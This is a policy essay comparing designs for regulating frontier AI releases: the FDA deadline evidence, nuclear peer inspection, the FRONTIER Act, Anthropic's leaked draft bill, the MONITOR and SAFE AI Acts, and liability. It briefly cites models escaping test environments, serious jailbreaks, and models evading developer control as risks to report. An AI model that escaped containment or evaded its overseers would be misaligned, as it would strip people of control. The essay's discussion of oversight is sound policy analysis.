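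Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the deadlines using approval times for all the new kinds of drug that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They first checked whether approvals had begun to bunch up before the deadlines after the user-fee law. Then they compared the later safety problems of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those of drugs approved at other times.

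Their 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported more problems among the drugs approved just before their deadlines. The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the results. Carpenter admitted to errors in the data, but said the FDA's own records contained errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The revised figures covered 1993 to 2005:

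| Approval date | Drugs | Share later flagged for severe safety problems |
|---|---|---|
| Near the deadline | 88 | 15% |
| Any other time | 226 | 5% |

Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* gives the figures for the second group. A severe problem could mean, for example, that the drug later needed a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest.

The percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few mistakes in the records could noticeably change the result. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval of 2 to 18 percentage points for the gap between the groups, so the gap is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is very uncertain.

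It is also unclear whether the deadlines caused the gap. Reviewers may finish easy applications early and take longer over difficult drugs, which would be riskier under any schedule. The comparison group partly tests this, because it also includes drugs that the FDA approved after their deadlines. If difficulty were the whole explanation, those drugs should also have had many problems, narrowing the gap.

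FDA official Douglas Throckmorton objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline anyway, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. But the revised study put only 88 of 314 drugs in that group, so the two sides must have been counting differently. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later criticised a larger follow-up study by Carpenter and other colleagues for clear data errors and for leaving out obvious variables that might explain the link. The evidence justifies some worry about rushed decisions, but not a confident estimate of the harm. The study also didn't measure how many patients benefited from getting drugs sooner.

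The June order gives officials up to 30 days with an AI model, which could create the same rush. But the FDA can refuse approval or ask for more evidence, and the company can't sell the drug in the meantime. Under the order, a developer may go ahead after 30 days even if testers have barely started investigating a serious problem. An AI standard with a deadline should let officials extend the review once, for a limited time, if they give written reasons. This would preserve most of the speed developers want.

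The FDA's user fees are also a working model for charging AI developers a standard fee for testing, though CAISI might then worry about losing the income.

It would be very hard to check whether a deadline for approving AI models was doing harm. Carpenter's group had hundreds of drugs to study and reasonably clear signs of trouble, such as black-box warnings, which have no agreed equivalent for AI. To reliably detect a difference between problem rates of 5% and 15%, a similar study would need about 140 AI models approved near the deadline and 140 approved earlier. If officials reviewed 20 models a year, that would take 14 years even if the two groups were equal in size, and by then the results would describe models that nobody used any more.

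### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back emergency cooling water, but realised their mistake in time. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted. President Carter's commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the warning from Davis-Besse hadn't reached the Three Mile Island operators. The commission called on the industry to set its own standards of excellence and check that companies met them.

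The American nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each American plant for about two weeks. The team includes INPO staff and employees of other power companies. They watch operators at work, interview staff and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which go beyond the legal minimum. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It also collects reports of mistakes and near misses and sends the lessons to other plants.

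INPO can't fine anybody or close a plant. It relies mainly on embarrassing the industry's chief executives, who hear about each other's ratings at a private meeting. The plants' owners also face some financial pressure, because their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, expects them to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes every reactor's owner contribute to damages from a very large accident at any other plant, so each owner has a stake in the others' safety. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason.

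Rees also showed how much INPO depended on the government. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company that ran the plant a harsh letter blaming its top management, and its leading executives soon left. The letter carried more weight because the NRC had already closed the plant and could keep it closed.

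American plants became more reliable and had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after 1979, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and owners had their own financial reasons to avoid shutdowns. Peer inspection has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO's inspections nor the NRC's had found the damage.

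Sharing near misses is probably the easiest part of INPO's work to transfer to AI. If one developer's model escapes from a test environment, the others need to know how before their next models can do the same. The task force's planned warning system would report such incidents to the government, but it would be more useful if other developers also received the lessons. A rating system would be harder to set up because AI lacks long-established measures like those nuclear inspectors use, such as unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. AI companies could start by counting escapes and serious jailbreaks, though a company that looks harder for problems would get a worse score.

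AI also lacks a backstop regulator like the NRC, which publishes its rules, inspects plants regularly and can close them. The Commerce Department has shown that it can take a model offline, but developers can't look up what would make it do so. A company that can't tell which failures will bring a shutdown has a reason to hide all its failures, including from its peers.

Competition is another obstacle. In 1979 most American power companies served separate areas, so one company lost few customers by showing another how it ran its reactors. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, alongside stronger government regulation, but warned that oil companies compete more than power companies did and guard their technology more closely.

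AI developers are at least as secretive, and there are far fewer of them. A nuclear inspector from Georgia could visit a plant in Illinois without helping a rival. If the accord's signatories inspected each other, Anthropic would have to let engineers from OpenAI or Google look at its unreleased models. The signatories would probably need an independent body with its own staff instead, and it would have to pay them well enough to keep them from joining the companies they inspect.

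## What rules have been proposed to replace case-by-case agreements?

Congress is considering several bills that would replace private agreements like the one over Fable 5 with rules for every large developer. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the main one, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

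Trahan has since produced a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that she was still talking to Obernolte, but he hadn't formally joined it. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, which probably helps the stricter bills, though President Trump could still veto them.

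### The FRONTIER Act

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides the work of writing a standard among Congress, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and developers. Congress sets the general test that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The thresholds for "catastrophic" are the same as in California's law: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Under Secretary writes minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks after public comment, and each developer then sets its own capability thresholds. In the invented hospital example, the developer would probably pick the threshold of 20 break-ins per 100 novices, and somebody else would judge whether it was low enough.

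Independent verification organisations are private bodies licensed by the Under Secretary. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the past three years must hire one to assess whether its safeguards are adequate. The September accord's auditors, by contrast, only have to check that controls are "operating as intended". The verifier reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. Developers in the next tier down need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks.

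Developers don't need permission to launch a model, but the Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict one that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too urgent.

This provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must hand over the evidence and justify the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but it can challenge a provisional one there only by arguing that the law itself is unconstitutional.

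A shutdown as short as Fable 5's 18 days could therefore end before a judge reviewed it. Still, the developer would be much better off than Anthropic was in June. The order would have to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity" and state what would end the restriction. The Secretary could also limit the order to particular users or uses instead of forcing a worldwide shutdown.

The bill bars every other official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This doesn't clearly rule out another letter like Lutnick's, which cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Officials could argue that this danger is a different reason from imminent catastrophic risk, and keep using export controls.

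The July text also covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the Under Secretary can raise that threshold but not lower it. Like California's law, the bill would therefore probably miss most of the 2026 Claude models, so neither the verifiers nor the emergency orders would apply to them. The sponsors' reason for narrow coverage is understandable. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said that tying the rules to large investments avoids "one-size-fits-all mandates" and spares smaller companies red tape, but the spending thresholds already provide most of that protection.

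The title of a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, seems a fair criticism. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, and developers' fees pay for a public register of developers, but no section of the July text funds the much harder work of licensing verifiers.

### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill's central rule would require the Commerce Department, before suspending a model, to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's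 control. No other agency could suspend a model.

Independent evaluators would test the models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. They would have to register with the department but could certify themselves (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The judge would decide "without deference" to the evaluators or the department, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

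Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge who had already found an imminent danger to 50 people would presumably consider that harm anyway. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models because of catastrophic risk, and Calvin's stronger objection is that this would make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.

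Hashim's most important criticism is that the draft is rigid. It would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and it would override state laws on transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Only Congress could then tighten the rules, which is a serious flaw in a law about models that don't exist yet. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escapes from containment and automated AI research.

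Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies" that it had been promoting to lawmakers since June. After several days of criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems. The draft already left child-safety and civil-rights laws unaffected, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's response addresses the objection about state laws better than the objections about courts and evaluators.

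The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is more afraid of a government that enforces rules against it than of one that can't enforce rules against everyone. That fear is reasonable after the June shutdown and the Pentagon's retaliation. But a court requirement would slow a competent administration just as much as a hostile one.

### Should developers hire their own testers?

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers resemble a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Under their proposal, a government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to meet it. Companies must buy regulation from one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government revokes the licence of any that miss the target. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, whose draft kept the private testers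 but dropped the licence.

This arrangement would suit future models because verifiers can change their tests without waiting for Congress. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing a single testing method into law. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) also prefers licensed specialists to detailed technical standards in a statute.

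Companies want lenient evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft forbids only payment that depends on the result, so an evaluator could still be lenient in order to win next year's contract.

Suppose a verifier has four clients that each pay it $5 million a year. If it reports a strict finding about one client, it loses that client and $5 million. If it gives that client a false pass, it keeps all four, unless officials find out and revoke its licence, in which case it loses all $20 million. On money alone, the false pass is the better choice if the chance of getting caught is below 25%. If the verifier had no licence to revoke, it would risk only its reputation.

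The FRONTIER Act tries to catch more faulty assessments by verifiers. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, and must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning. Verifiers must also disclose who funds them. But the Act protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

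Revoking a verifier's licence after a failure is also a weak threat if failures are rare. A careless verifier could approve models for years before one caused a disaster, and revocation would not undo the harm. It would be better for the government to assign verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers from a common fee. A verifier would then lose nothing by reporting a strict finding, though officials would need to avoid favouring compliant verifiers themselves.

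### Licences and government testers

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent verification organisations doing the testing. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the bill on December 3. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), citing social media as an example of failed self-regulation.

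The SAFE AI Act would give the government more of the work. Its sponsors, Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy, first published an outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before they were used internally or released. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

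The bill would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Because a limit on how quickly models gain abilities applies to the change from one model to the next, this bill deals with successor models more directly than any other.

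The strongest argument for a licence is that officials can act before anyone gets hurt, without having to prove an emergency. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked Senate leaders for binding, government-set standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They didn't specifically ask for a licence, but a binding standard needs some way to stop a model that fails it.

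Critics such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute already object to the informal licensing of 2026, and a statute would make that licensing permanent. An understaffed agency could be slow to approve harmless models. Officials could also use approvals to reward friendly companies, although a statute with published criteria would make this harder than it is now. American licensing can't stop people from downloading a foreign open-weight model like GLM-5.3.

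The SAFE AI Act's other problem is that most of it would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. The power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately, but if Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the rest would begin in September 2028. At the recent rate of progress, the best models would gain about 21 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in those 18 months, almost as much as the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

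### Transparency, with liability afterwards

A lighter approach would let developers release models when they like, but require them to publish their safety practices and hold them responsible for damage their models cause. State laws already cover much of the transparency part. For the rest, senators discussed a "duty of care" in September that would let the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Some safety groups and Senator Maria Cantwell wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models.

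Liability works by making a developer pay for the risks it takes. Say a month of extra testing would cost a developer $50 million and remove a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected damage is $100 million, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would do the testing. But if victims could trace the disaster to the model only 40% of the time, the developer would expect to pay $40 million and would skip the testing. A company with only $3 billion to lose would also skip it, because a 1% chance of losing everything costs it $30 million on average.

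Liability works worst for catastrophes, because the damage can exceed what the company owns. It works better for incidents like the Hugging Face hack, where everyone knows which developer was responsible. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That fits the hack well, but it fits the hospital example less well because the novice, not the model, chooses to attack.

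The designs differ most in who can stop a release:

| Design | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who can block a release | How a developer appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Under Secretary sets minimums, developers set thresholds | Licensed verifiers that developers hire | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Hearing at the department, then a court |
| Anthropic's draft | Mostly developers | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal judge | In court, before any order |
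| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Independent verifiers | The regulator, by withholding approval | Presumably by suing the agency |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government | Government staff inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Presumably by suing the agency |
| Transparency with liability | Developers, then courts after an accident | Developers | Nobody in advance | Ordinary appeal against a judgment |

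### Safeguards for any of these designs

Some protections against arbitrary decisions would be useful whoever had the power to block a release. The most basic is published criteria with a classified annex, and the FRONTIER Act comes close to this. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must apply any testing methods the department has published and include the results. But nothing requires the Secretary to publish methods, so a Secretary who publishes none avoids this duty.

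What happens when a deadline passes matters more than the deadline itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, orders lapse, so the model is no longer blocked if officials have not acted, whereas an ordinary licence keeps it blocked until they approve it. A licensing law could instead treat the lack of a decision as approval, after one extension for late findings.

Written reasons help later developers as well as the one that receives them, because a company training a successor could read why an earlier model failed and design its safeguards accordingly. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions, but a provisional order could lapse without a public explanation.

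The July bill doesn't expressly require officials to treat comparable models alike. A court might still strike down a final order as "arbitrary" if the Secretary couldn't explain why a competitor's similar model stayed available. It would be more useful to require officials to run the same test on a model's closest competitors before restricting it, or soon afterwards in an emergency. In June, that would have produced a government version of Anthropic's comparison of eight models.

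Courts help only a developer willing to sue the agency that will review its next model. An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, could check a sample of decisions without waiting for a complaint and look at classified evidence. An inspector general can't overturn a decision, so this would supplement court review. The FRONTIER Act instead requires the Secretary to report to Congress twice a year on every order.

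Finally, the rules need dates for revision. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly review of the minimum requirements for frameworks, which is much better than Anthropic's draft. It also requires a review of the coverage thresholds every two years, but that review would be more useful if officials could lower the thresholds.

### One model under two bills

Suppose the hypothetical successor model is ready in May 2028, took more than 10^26 operations to train, and has a developer large enough to need a verifier. With the model's safeguards on, 15 in 100 novices still break into the mock hospital network, although the limit was fewer than 8. On May 1, an outside tester concludes that attacks on real hospitals could seriously injure more than 50 people and that the danger is imminent. The developer thinks the mock network was unrealistically easy to break into and plans to launch on May 10.

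The legal deadlines below come from the July FRONTIER Act and reports of Anthropic's draft, while the other dates are invented:

| Date | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| May 4 | Verifier's deadline to alert the Secretary | Evaluator's deadline to alert the department |
| May 8 | After a weekend's notice, the Secretary issues a provisional order | Lawyers are preparing a case |
| May 10 | No launch | The developer launches |
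| May 15 | The developer asks for a hearing | The department asks a judge to block the model |
| June 2 | The hearing is under way | The judge orders the developer to withdraw the model |
| June 14 | Deadline for the hearing decision, and the Secretary upholds the order | The model is offline |
| June 15 | The Secretary issues a final order, and the developer can now sue | The developer is working on better safeguards |
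| July 3 | With better safeguards, only 6 novices in 100 get in, and the developer asks the Secretary to lift the order | The developer takes the same result to the judge |
| July 17 | Deadline for an answer, and the Secretary agrees | The judge agrees |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the model launches 68 days late. Under Anthropic's draft, attackers can use the weaker version for 23 days, and then paying customers lose a product they had started to rely on. If the developer had released the weights, withdrawing the model would achieve very little. A judge could close most of this gap by issuing a temporary order before May 10, but the department would have to be ready to argue its case within days of hearing from the evaluator.

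If the developer was right about the mock network and real hospitals were in little danger, it would launch on time under Anthropic's draft, and the department would probably lose in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the launch could wait until June 14, or longer if the Secretary refused to admit the mistake. A five-week delay seems a smaller risk than releasing a model that might injure dozens of people. But the Secretary who issued the order also decides the outcome of the hearing. Letting a judge review a provisional order within ten days would keep the power to stop a dangerous model quickly and make a mistaken order much less harmful.
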